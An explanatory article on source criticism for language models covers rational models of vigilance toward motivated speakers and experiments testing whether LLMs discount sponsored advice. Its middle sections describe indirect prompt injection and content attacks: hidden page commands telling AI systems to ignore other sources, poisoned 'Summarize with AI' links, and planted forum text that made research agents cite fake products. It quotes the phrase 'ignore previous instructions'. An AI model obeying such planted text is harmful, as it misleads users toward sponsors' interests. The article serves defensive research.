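# Teaching language models to reason about why a retrieved document was written

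## What it means to ask why a document was written

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, often search the web before they answer. A *retrieved document* is a text that a model fetches in this way and that neither its user nor its developer wrote. Many retrieved documents come from people who want something from their readers. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the examples of newspaper opinion pieces, posts by political partisans, word-of-mouth promotion and online reviews.

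Teaching a model to reason about why a document was written means teaching it to work out what the author wanted, who paid for the document, and who the intended readers were, and then to weight the document accordingly. Historians, journalists and fact-checkers do this routinely, but builders of AI systems have asked it of their models much less often. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, observed that researchers do not typically expect a model to distrust what it retrieves.

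### Three pages about a supplement

Suppose a user asks an assistant which supplement to take for tiredness, and the search returns three pages.

- A medical journal's review of clinical trials concludes that one ingredient helps people who are deficient in it and does little for anyone else.
- A lifestyle blog ranks ten products and puts one brand at the top. The brand paid for the ranking, and the blogger does not mention it.
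- A shop's product page looks ordinary on screen. Its code contains a line, invisible to visitors, that tells any AI system to recommend the shop's capsules and ignore other sources.

A careful human reader would ask different questions about each document. With the medical review, the reader would ask who funded the trials and whether its authors have ties to a manufacturer. The reader would also ask whether they wrote it for doctors treating deficient patients, in which case it may have little to offer a healthy person who is merely tired. With the blog, the reader would ask why this brand came first, whether the blogger tested anything, and whether the links earn a commission. The shop wants to sell capsules, so the reader would discount its praise. A reader who then found the hidden line would not feel obliged to obey it, and would treat it as evidence about the shop.

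The case is made up, but it has real parts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) reproduces an answer that the search assistant Perplexity gave to a query for the multivitamins that experts rate highest. The answer opens with "Based on expert reviews" and names a Performance Lab product as the best overall. It cites a blog on Performance Lab's own website, and only the web address shows that the source is the seller.

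Hidden lines like the shop's also exist. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 commands aimed at AI systems. One site carried the same text on 540 pages, telling the AI to disregard its instructions, treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source. Microsoft (2026), in a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, found a related method in use by 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups, and some of them in health. They hid commands in "Summarize with AI" buttons that told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These commands were in a link that the user clicked, so they were not part of a retrieved document.

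### How a document reaches the model

The assistant first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of candidates for each query. In a private document collection, the ranking usually compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that approximate the meaning of a text, and the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's rank highest. Software may then filter the list. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a filter that scores the top 100 candidates, drops some and leaves the rest in their original order. The software then copies the remaining text into the model's *context*, the text that the model works from as it writes. It may copy the whole page or only the short snippet that a search engine shows under each result.

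Deep-research agents go through this cycle many times for one question before they write a report. A planted text must still be retrieved to influence anyone, which is why *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes retrieval as the bottleneck of such attacks.

This process selects mainly for relevance, and a seller can write a highly relevant page. People already practise this as a trade called *generative engine optimisation*, designing web content so that AI systems will retrieve or cite it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, cite earlier work showing that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an answer. A careful reader would normally take those features as signs of quality.

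Anyone with an account can also write or edit much of what agents retrieve. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to three open-source research agents and found that 17–23% of the URLs they retrieved led to user-generated content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. Commercial assistants often draw on very different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, compared the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini displayed for identical queries. The two shared 5.4% of their domains on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. Two people who ask different assistants the same question about supplements may therefore get answers based on entirely different sellers, publishers and forum users.

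Once retrieved text is in the context, little separates it from everything else there. A model processes language as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers' instructions, users' questions and outside documents deserve different levels of trust, but they are "serialized into a single token sequence" (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026), and the same layers of the network process all of it. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends. Such markers and role labels are useful but are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

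The model may also see a different page from the one a person sees. Someone using a browser notices the logo, the layout and the small grey word "sponsored", but not comments in the code. Depending on how the software extracts the text, a model may get the comments but not the layout. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the commands they confirmed were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

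The assistant then writes its answer, often in its own voice. In the shopping audit, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers where it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The audit does not trace those preferences to sponsored pages, but a user who reads "I would buy this one" cannot tell from that statement who else wants them to buy the product.

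### Aim, sponsor and audience

Asking why someone wrote a document means inferring three things. The *persuasive aim* is what the author or sponsor wants readers to believe or do. The *sponsor* is whoever pays for, directs or benefits from the text, whether or not the text names them. The *audience* is the human or machine readers the author wrote for.

| Document | Persuasive aim | Sponsor | Audience |
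|---|---|---|---|
| Medical review | Acceptance of its reading of the trials | A university or public funder, perhaps a manufacturer | Doctors and researchers |
| Paid blog ranking | Purchase of one brand | The brand, unnamed | Shoppers, and the search engines that lead them there |
| Shop page with hidden line | Purchase of the capsules, and obedience from the model | The shop | Shoppers for the visible text, AI systems for the hidden line |

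Audience matters because the same words can serve different purposes for different readers. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 31,206 matches. About half were not attacks, but appeared in tutorials, documentation, source code and news stories about attacks. To separate these from real attacks, the researchers asked whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated system or only described or quoted one. Google's own scan of the public web also produced many false alarms from research papers and educational posts. A filter that looks only for the phrase would remove this material along with the attacks.

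### Motive, competence and truth

An author's motive is separate from their competence, and neither settles whether a claim is true. According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both vary with the circumstances. In the paper's example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell, even though her knowledge is the same.

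Psychologists distinguish vigilance of competence from *vigilance of motives*, which means adjusting how much one believes a source based on its intentions and incentives. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports experiments in which people discounted advice when a selfish adviser profited from it, but incentives raised their trust when the adviser and listener shared the pay-off. A formal model of trust predicts this pattern.

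A source with a stake in what readers believe can still be right. For example, a company that sells iron tablets is correct that iron treats iron deficiency. Sperber and colleagues note that when a true statement and a false one would serve a speaker equally well, the true one may be preferable because it is easier to manage. They also note that a speaker who deals with the same people repeatedly has a reputation to protect.

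A source with nothing to gain can still be wrong, because its author was ignorant or wasn't being serious. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The post would have passed a check for commercial interest, since nobody was selling glue, but a reader who asked what its author was trying to do would have seen the joke.

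Motive matters most when readers have to take the author's word. Sperber and colleagues distinguish accepting a statement because of who made it from accepting an argument because its steps are sound. If the shop's page links to a published trial, the model can read the trial itself. The shop's interest affects which trials it links to, but not what they found. The model has no such evidence to check for the blogger's "I felt better within a week", so it can only judge how credible the blogger is.

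### Vigilance in people, source criticism in the professions

Sperber and colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for a set of mental mechanisms that, they propose, protect people from being misinformed by others. They treat it as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people stroll among strangers without fear partly because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

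Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed volunteers statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted volunteers during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, suggesting that people believe first and need extra effort to doubt. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing of interest follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. In later experiments with statements whose falsity would matter to the listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

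They also argue that if people trusted by default and became critical only when circumstances called for it, they would need some way to notice those circumstances, which already takes vigilance. An assistant that considers motives only when a page seems suspicious has the same problem, because the paid ranking in the supplement case does not seem suspicious.

Sperber and colleagues also separate understanding a message from accepting it. A speaker wants listeners to understand her message and to believe it or act on it, but they can understand it without doing either. Similarly, a model that reads the shop's hidden line should be able to work out that the line is a command, and whom it serves, without carrying it out.

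Professionals practice this kind of vigilance through *source criticism*, which means gathering evidence about a document's context, reliability and leanings before relying on it. Schlichtkrull writes that historians and journalists use several sources, show readers the evidence about each one's leanings, and explain why sources disagree. The International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to disclose a source's interests where a reader might reasonably think those interests affect its accuracy. In Schlichtkrull's preliminary experiments, a popular chatbot that did not use source criticism relied on Syrian state news and ended up denying war crimes.

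### Deception, propaganda and attacks on models

Several terms describe texts whose authors mean to mislead or to steer, and they differ mainly in who is acting and how.

- *Disinformation* is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads on purpose, to cause harm or for profit. A supplement company that publishes invented trial results is spreading disinformation. A customer who believes the results and passes them on is not.
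- *Propaganda* promotes a political cause or a government through slanted selection and presentation, and its individual statements may all be true. A state broadcaster might cover every hospital its army rebuilds and none that it bombed.
- An *influence operation* is an organised effort, often by a state and often concealed, to change what a population believes or does. An intelligence service might run dozens of websites that pose as local newspapers in another country before an election.
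- An *injected instruction* is a command that someone places in a retrieved document so that the model will obey it, like the line in the shop's code. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that it may work even without any direct input from the user.
- A *content attack* tries to steer a model through false or slanted information that contains no command to it. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and a research agent then reported that the restaurant came highly recommended.

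Zhang and colleagues also tried a content attack on supplement advice, after a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that it was a target of such manipulation. They altered the agent's search results without changing the live web. Across 460 questions, the agent received the planted text 99 times, and 46 of its reports (10%) mentioned a nonexistent compound.

A command aimed at a model looks out of place in a product page, but a satisfied customer could have written the restaurant sentence word for word on a food forum. It is an attack because of who posted it and why, and the text alone may contain no evidence of either. In the *SearchInject* experiment, for instance, the defender had no reliable information about who owned a page or where its content came from.

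We therefore need evidence on whether language models can infer a document's aim, sponsor and audience from its text and from what they can look up about its source, and on whether making that inference improves what they do next. A model might correctly identify the brand behind the blog and still recommend the brand's product. It might also discard the medical review because a manufacturer paid for one of the trials, which would be *false suspicion*, the rejection of an accurate and useful document.

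## How much a motive should lower trust

A reader who learns that a blogger earns a commission should trust the blogger's recommendation less. How much less depends on what the blogger would have written about a bad product. If the blogger would have praised it too, the praise carries no information about quality, but if the blogger would have kept quiet, the commission hardly matters.

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) expressed this idea in equations in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested them on more than a thousand people. The model uses what a source stands to gain and how much it cares about the reader to calculate how strongly the reader should believe it. Wu and colleagues later used it as a benchmark for language models.

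### From motive to belief

The rational model extends the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, a mathematical account of how listeners get more from a sentence than its literal meaning. In Oktar and colleagues' illustration, a dog owner says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal". Both are true, but a mammal could also be an elephant. Listeners who assume the owner is trying to inform them can learn from the choice of words as well as from their literal meaning. The standard framework assumes that speakers are cooperative, but the rational model lets the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

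Suppose the listener has to choose an action *a*, such as buying a product. The action is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker. The speaker cares about a weighted mix of the two:

R_joint(a) = λ·R_L(a) + (1 − λ)·R_S(a)

The weight λ is the speaker's *benevolence*. At λ = 0 the speaker considers only their own gain, and at λ = 1 only the listener's.

The speaker then picks words by their expected effect on a *literal listener*, an imagined person who takes every statement at face value and tends to choose whichever action then looks best. The probability that the speaker makes a statement *u* is

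P(u) ∝ exp(β · Σ R_joint(a) · π(a | u))

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the literal listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding statement. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks the best one. The formula has no term for honesty itself, so the speaker tells the truth only when it leads to the action the speaker prefers.

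The actual listener is vigilant and reasons backwards from the statement. For each possible value of the product and each possible motive, this listener works out how likely the speaker would have been to say *u*. The listener multiplies that likelihood by how plausible the combination was beforehand, then adds up the results over all the motives:

P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) · P(R_L) · P(R_S) · P(λ)

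Oktar and colleagues simulated a listener choosing among three actions, each worth 0 or 1 to either party, with β = 10. When a purely selfish speaker said that one action was worth 1, the listener's belief did not change. As λ rose, the belief moved further towards the stated value.

### Explaining away

The drop in trust comes from a common pattern in causal reasoning called *explaining away*. Someone who sees water on a window may think it is raining. If they then notice that the lawn sprinkler is on, rain should seem less likely, because the sprinkler accounts for the water. This holds even if the sprinkler runs at times unrelated to the weather.

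Someone may recommend a product because it is good or because they earn a commission on it. A reader who finds out about the commission has less reason to think that quality was the cause, even if the reader doesn't believe that companies pay commissions mainly on bad products.

The following example simplifies the rational model and uses invented numbers. A source either recommends a product or stays silent. The reader buys the product if the source recommends it, and otherwise takes an alternative worth 0.5. The product is worth 0 or 1 to the reader, with equal odds. A sale is worth R_S = 1 to the source if there is a commission and R_S = 0 if there is not. With only two options, the speaker's formula reduces to the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability:

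P(recommend) = logistic(10 · [λ(R_L − 0.5) + (1 − λ)R_S])

Without a commission, a fairly selfish source (λ = 0.2) recommends a good product with probability logistic(1), or 0.73, because the bracket equals 0.1. It recommends a bad product with probability logistic(−1), or 0.27. The reader's belief that a recommended product is good is therefore 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. With a commission, these probabilities become logistic(9) and logistic(7), both above 0.999, so the source recommends the product almost regardless of quality and the reader's belief stays at 0.50.

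| Source | Commission | Recommends a good product | Recommends a bad product | Belief after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | No | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8) | No | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8) | Yes | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

The commission makes the selfish source's recommendation almost uninformative, but the benevolent source's only slightly less informative. If the benevolent source stays silent despite the commission, the reader can be almost certain that the product is bad.

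The selfish source's paid praise leaves the reader's estimate at 0.50, where it started, so it is not evidence for or against the product. This calculation therefore doesn't justify an assistant in marking a product down because someone paid for a good review.

### How people compare

Oktar and colleagues first ran a small study with 77 people, then the two larger experiments reported in *Rational vigilance*. They preregistered both of the larger experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

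In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card for all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be for the adviser, and the researchers used these ratings as λ and R_S respectively.

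Participants trusted advice less as the bonus grew, and the drop was smaller for advisers they considered benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the average ratings correlated with the rational model's predictions at .96 for the card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription.

These correlations are less decisive than they look, because they describe averages and because the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the participants' answers. For individual participants, the mean correlation was .60. A much cruder rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained about as much of the variation in the ratings (31.9%, against 31.7% for the rational model). The rational model did better only at predicting how benevolence changes the effect of a bonus.

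The second experiment separated the two explanations by giving advisers and listeners a shared interest. The 555 participants read that the card's bonus would be split equally between the adviser and the new customer. In the house version, good houses that had to sell quickly came with high commissions and steep discounts. In the medical version, drug companies paid doctors based on their past success in treating patients. The crude rule still predicts that a larger incentive lowers trust, but the rational model predicts that it raises trust.

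Trust rose, and the rational model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .96 in all three versions. The crude rule's predictions correlated negatively, at −.59, −.21 and −.49. No single rule of that kind can fit both experiments, because incentives would have to lower trust in one and raise it in the other. People might still switch between simple rules depending on the situation, as *Rational vigilance* acknowledges.

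The worked example shows the same reversal. Suppose the manufacturer pays commissions mainly on its better products, so the chance that a product is good is 80% when there is a commission and 20% when there is not. After the selfish source recommends a product, the reader should put the chance that it is good at 80% if there is a commission and only 40% if there is none. When the source earns a commission, its recommendation still adds almost nothing, and the reader's confidence comes from knowing how the payments work.

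The researchers explained the shared pay-offs to participants, corrected wrong answers about them, and excluded 83 people who did not understand. The experiment shows that people can use a shared interest once they know about it, but does not test whether they would notice one on an ordinary web page.

### What the reader has to supply

The rational model turns motives into a degree of belief, but the reader has to supply the motives. It also assumes that the speaker knows what each action is worth to the listener, so it leaves out competence, which matters a great deal for amateur advice. Suppose the benevolent source in the worked example earns no commission but judges products correctly only 70% of the time. The reader's belief after a recommendation should then be 0.69 instead of 0.98. An honest but poorly informed blogger can therefore deserve less trust than a knowledgeable one who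 earns a commission.

Participants in both experiments also knew exactly what the adviser would earn. The equations allow for uncertainty about this through the term P(R_S), but someone has to choose its value. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the selfish source has a hidden commission, belief after a recommendation should be about 0.58, between the 0.73 for a source known to have no commission and the 0.50 for one known to have one. The recommendation should also raise the reader's estimate that a commission exists from 50% to 67%, since a paid source recommends more often.

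Benevolence is even harder to estimate, because readers disagree about it. *Rational vigilance* suggests that this may be one reason why political opponents disagree more after hearing the same testimony, since each side assumes that the other's informants are selfish. Both sides can apply the equations correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One way to estimate λ is from a source's conduct. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that does this, revising its estimate after each piece of advice.

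### Misleading with true statements

In the experiments, an adviser either recommended something or did not. Most persuasive pages also give facts, and an author can mislead readers with facts that are all true. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues distinguish between lying, misleading (actively encouraging a false conclusion), and giving little or no relevant information.

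*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The paper models two kinds of listener. Credulous listeners, who assumed that speakers wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said. Someone who could have reported that most patients improved would be unlikely to say only that some did, so a vigilant listener infers that most probably did not. Vigilant listeners recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade, but they took longer.

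How much a reader should discount selected facts depends on how many facts the author had to choose from. Suppose that 60% of customers report feeling better if a supplement works, and 30% do if it does not. The reader starts with even odds that it works, and a page shows three happy customers.

- If the seller had only three reports, belief that the supplement works should rise to 0.89.
- If the seller chose the three from ten reports, belief should rise only to 0.62.
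- If the seller chose them from fifty, belief should stay at 0.50, because a useless product would also have produced three happy customers.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a similar situation with people. A sender saw a hidden value and several pieces of evidence about it, and could show some of them to a receiver, who then guessed the value. Senders wanted high guesses but could not fabricate evidence. The researchers varied how many pieces the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender could choose from (the same number, ten, or fifty).

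Senders showed more favourable evidence when they had more to choose from. Receivers rightly became more sceptical in response, but their guesses were still too high on average. They made similar mistakes whether senders hid evidence or selected it, but selection was far more common and so caused more error overall. A minority of senders refused to show flattering evidence when the hidden value was low, which a sender with no regard for honesty would not do.

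Receivers in this experiment knew how much evidence the sender had, but a reader of a supplement page usually does not know how many customers complained. According to Farina and colleagues, rules that force sellers to disclose a certain amount of evidence would not help much when sellers have plenty of favourable evidence to choose from.

In a randomised experiment, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) found that false claims moved people's opinions no more than selectively presented true ones. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes steering the beliefs of language models with truthful fragments alone. Ordinary fact-checking software is poorly suited to catching this kind of selection because, as *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) points out, it typically checks whether evidence supports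 a claim and does not consider what the claim leaves out.

### What a biased text still reveals

A biased text can contain useful information, sometimes more than its author intended. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) studied cases where a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. This should happen when listeners expect a persuader to present the strongest evidence available. A supplement company has every reason to cite a favourable clinical trial, so if it offers only one customer's story, it probably has no such trial. In an experiment called the Stick Contest, a model that included these expectations accounted for people's judgements better than the alternative models did.

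Historians have a rule for extracting facts from boastful sources. Baruch Halpern, a historian of the Bible, named it the Tiglath-Pileser principle after an Assyrian king whose annals described looting raids as permanent conquests. The reader asks what is the least the king could have done to make the claim. If the claim is "I conquered Egypt", Halpern suggests the minimum could be a raid on a border station in the Sinai.

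Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, express this rule in logic. They define a relation between each possible situation and the claims an author in that situation might make. A reader who knows this relation can work back from a claim to every situation that could have produced it. If a supplement's label reads "clinically tested", for example, someone presumably ran a test, but the supplement may have failed it.

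The rule works only if something stops authors from inventing events. The king's original audience knew too much about his campaigns for him to make them up. A reader has no similar protection against a forum post praising a restaurant that does not exist, because nobody on the forum will check.

### Authors who expect a vigilant reader

The speaker in the rational model plans for a literal listener who believes what they hear. But many sponsors know that their readers are suspicious, and write accordingly. Conradie and colleagues compare some of them to a stage magician who lets the audience think they have spotted the trick so that they miss the real one. For example, a review site might admit to a small commission on every product but not disclose the large payment that decided which one came first. A reader who applied the equations to only the admitted commission would trust the ranking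 too much.

A reader can try to think one step further ahead, but people rarely keep this up for many steps. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) limits its simulated listeners to two levels of reasoning about other minds, citing evidence that people in strategic games seldom go beyond that. Listeners who reason less deeply than a claim requires interpret it more shallowly, which makes them easier to mislead.

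Vigilance can also change what authors publish. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) analyses a sender whose checkable claims must be true and whose audience can verify them with some effort. When checking becomes easier, the sender does best by providing less information, because bold claims invite scrutiny. This is a theoretical result about one kind of sender, but it suggests that sellers might respond to more vigilant AI assistants by writing vaguer pages with fewer checkable claims.

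## What models do with motives and source labels when left alone

Wu and colleagues tested ten language models from 2024 and early 2025 against the rational model. The best of them came close to it when a short story stated who was speaking and what they would earn. The researchers also tested three of the models on real sponsorship messages, where the models' answers hardly tracked those of the rational model.

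Other researchers have studied a simpler cue, a label identifying the kind of source a text comes from. Labels change models' answers, but in ways that have little to do with motive.

### Advice and spied answers

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to give them. They adapted a two-player game from psychology in which both players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers. After a first guess, Player 2 either receives a number that Player 1 chose to send as advice or "spies" on Player 1's actual answer, and can then revise the guess. Both players earn money if either is right in the cooperative version, while only the player with more correct answers earns money in the competitive version.

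GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Human players had only two seconds per picture, but a time limit doesn't make the task harder for a model, so the researchers added stray shapes and distorted the colours instead. Like people, both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when competing. The pattern held in a second version with other shapes and colours.

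This test was easy to pass because the instructions told Player 2 that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the true guess. The models only had to apply a warning they had just read.

In some runs the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering (*chain-of-thought prompting*). The models then moved more than 60% of the way towards Player 1's number in three of the four combinations of model and information type, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Wu and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as a sign that reasoning can amplify trust. That may be too harsh, because the models had good reason to follow Player 1, at least when the players shared the winnings. Player 1 had seen the easier picture, and the models' own first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

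### Four speakers and four incentives

The second experiment reused the credit card, house and prescription stories from the human studies. In the prescription story, a doctor prescribes a drug called Zorcidac after receiving $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 from its manufacturer. The doctor is someone the patient found online, a recommended doctor, a friend or the patient's mother.

Each language model made the same kinds of ratings as the human participants for all 16 combinations, but it rated trust and incentives in separate conversations from the drug. Wu and colleagues then measured how well the rational model's predictions, based on the trust and incentive ratings, correlated with the drug ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

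| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
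| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large conventional models did well. Their ratings matched people's ratings more closely than the rational model's, so they may have picked up human habits that the rational model leaves out. Small models did much worse. Step-by-step prompting made no significant difference here.

Surprisingly, all three *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, scored below the large conventional models. They also did worse when advising a user than when making the decision themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it played the patient but −0.14 when it was helping one. This would be a serious weakness in an assistant, since its usual job is to help users.

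Reasoning itself may not have been at fault. Wu and colleagues limited these models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut their reasoning short, and ran them 10 times per condition instead of the usual 40. DeepSeek-R1's trust and incentive ratings also went wrong in the assistant role. When the researchers put those ratings into the rational model, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at only 0.16, against 0.82 when DeepSeek-R1 was the patient. The ratings apparently no longer reflected how much a mother cares about her child, which noisy or truncated output could explain as easily as a lack of vigilance.

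### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, using SponsorBlock, a public database that marks where such segments begin and end. The products ranged from VPN subscriptions to nutrition powders. GPT-4o rewrote the transcripts to remove brand names, so the models could not rely on what they already knew about a brand.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then read the video's title, the channel's description and the transcript, and rated the product. In separate conversations, they rated how good the deal was for the YouTuber and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. The researchers ran each model as the viewer and as the viewer's assistant, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

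They then added a sentence to the prompts asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives".

| Language model | Correlations with the ordinary prompts | Correlations with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

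The sentence raised the correlation in all 12 comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. Even the highest correlation, 0.31, was far below what the same models achieved with the short stories. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4o what the speaker was trying to achieve, or whether the recommendation might be biased. Both alternatives usually helped less than naming intentions and incentives.

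Longer messages were harder. Wu and colleagues compared the shortest and longest quarters of the transcripts, with the added sentence in place. GPT-4o, answering directly as the viewer, had a correlation of 0.39 for the shortest quarter and none for the longest. The researchers suggest that the extra material in a real advertisement distracts models from the speaker's motives. If so, a full web page should be even harder.

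### What the low correlations mean

The correlations measure whether a language model's product ratings fit its own ratings of trust and incentive, not whether those product ratings are accurate. A model could score perfectly even if it naively assumed that every YouTuber was devoted to their viewers and rated the products accordingly.

A sensible language model could also score badly, because the rational model's predictions use only trust and incentives, while viewers know other things too. If a language model rated VPNs above mobile games because it knew something about both, its correlation with the rational model would fall even though it was no less vigilant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that the rational model does not account for evidence about a speaker's competence.

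The clips may also be too similar. In the stories, payments ranged from nothing to $10,000, and speakers ranged from strangers to mothers. In the videos, every speaker was a paid YouTuber, and none of the prompts gave the size of the payment. A narrow range of motives lowers the correlation even if the model's sensitivity to motive stays the same. For example, suppose a language model's ratings equal the rational model's predictions plus random noise, and the correlation between the two is 0.90. If the standard deviation of the predictions falls to a tenth of its original value and the noise does not change, the correlation drops to 0.20.

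The results for short and long transcripts hint that this happened. Six of the 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real data almost never produce that unless one set of numbers is constant, so the fitted rational model probably predicted the same rating for every clip in those groups.

The format also differed. A language model rated all 16 story combinations in one conversation, where it could compare them directly as the human participants had, but it rated each video in a new conversation. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing the chance to compare, and that part would have appeared even with perfectly clean text.

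The benefit of the added sentence is also a little uncertain, because Wu and colleagues appended it to the questions about trust and incentives as well as the question about quality. Thinking about motives in all three conversations could make the answers more consistent without improving the product ratings. But the sentence contained no new facts about any video, so the models already had the information they needed for any improvement it produced.

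### Newer models

All ten models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments on models from 2026. The nearest recent work deals with pressure from users. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. They measured how well each model told the two apart with a statistic from signal detection theory:

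d′ = z(H) − z(F)

d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of valid corrections the model accepts, F is the proportion of false corrections it accepts, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A model that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 10% of false ones has a d′ of 2.56. If it accepted 80% of false ones instead, its d′ would be only 0.44, although it would be just as willing to admit a real mistake.

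Only the two GPT-6 models in the study were good at telling valid challenges from invalid ones. When users cited a source that the models could not look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily, and four became worse at telling the challenges apart. The GPT-6 result suggests that the newest models may be harder to mislead than those Wu and colleagues tested. However, a model can resist a false challenge by rechecking its own answer, without considering what the user wants. The study does not show that GPT-6 would discount a paid review of an unfamiliar product, where it has no answer of its own to check.

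### What a source label does by itself

A search result often reveals little about its author beyond a name, such as that of a newspaper or a ministry. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of such names by giving 13 open-weight models two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in only one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was correct. Because everything was invented, the models could not have learned the answer in training.

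The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer when the tables had no sources. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A positive number means table A's source added more support than table B's. The researchers repeated every test with the tables in the opposite order because models often favour whichever option comes first.

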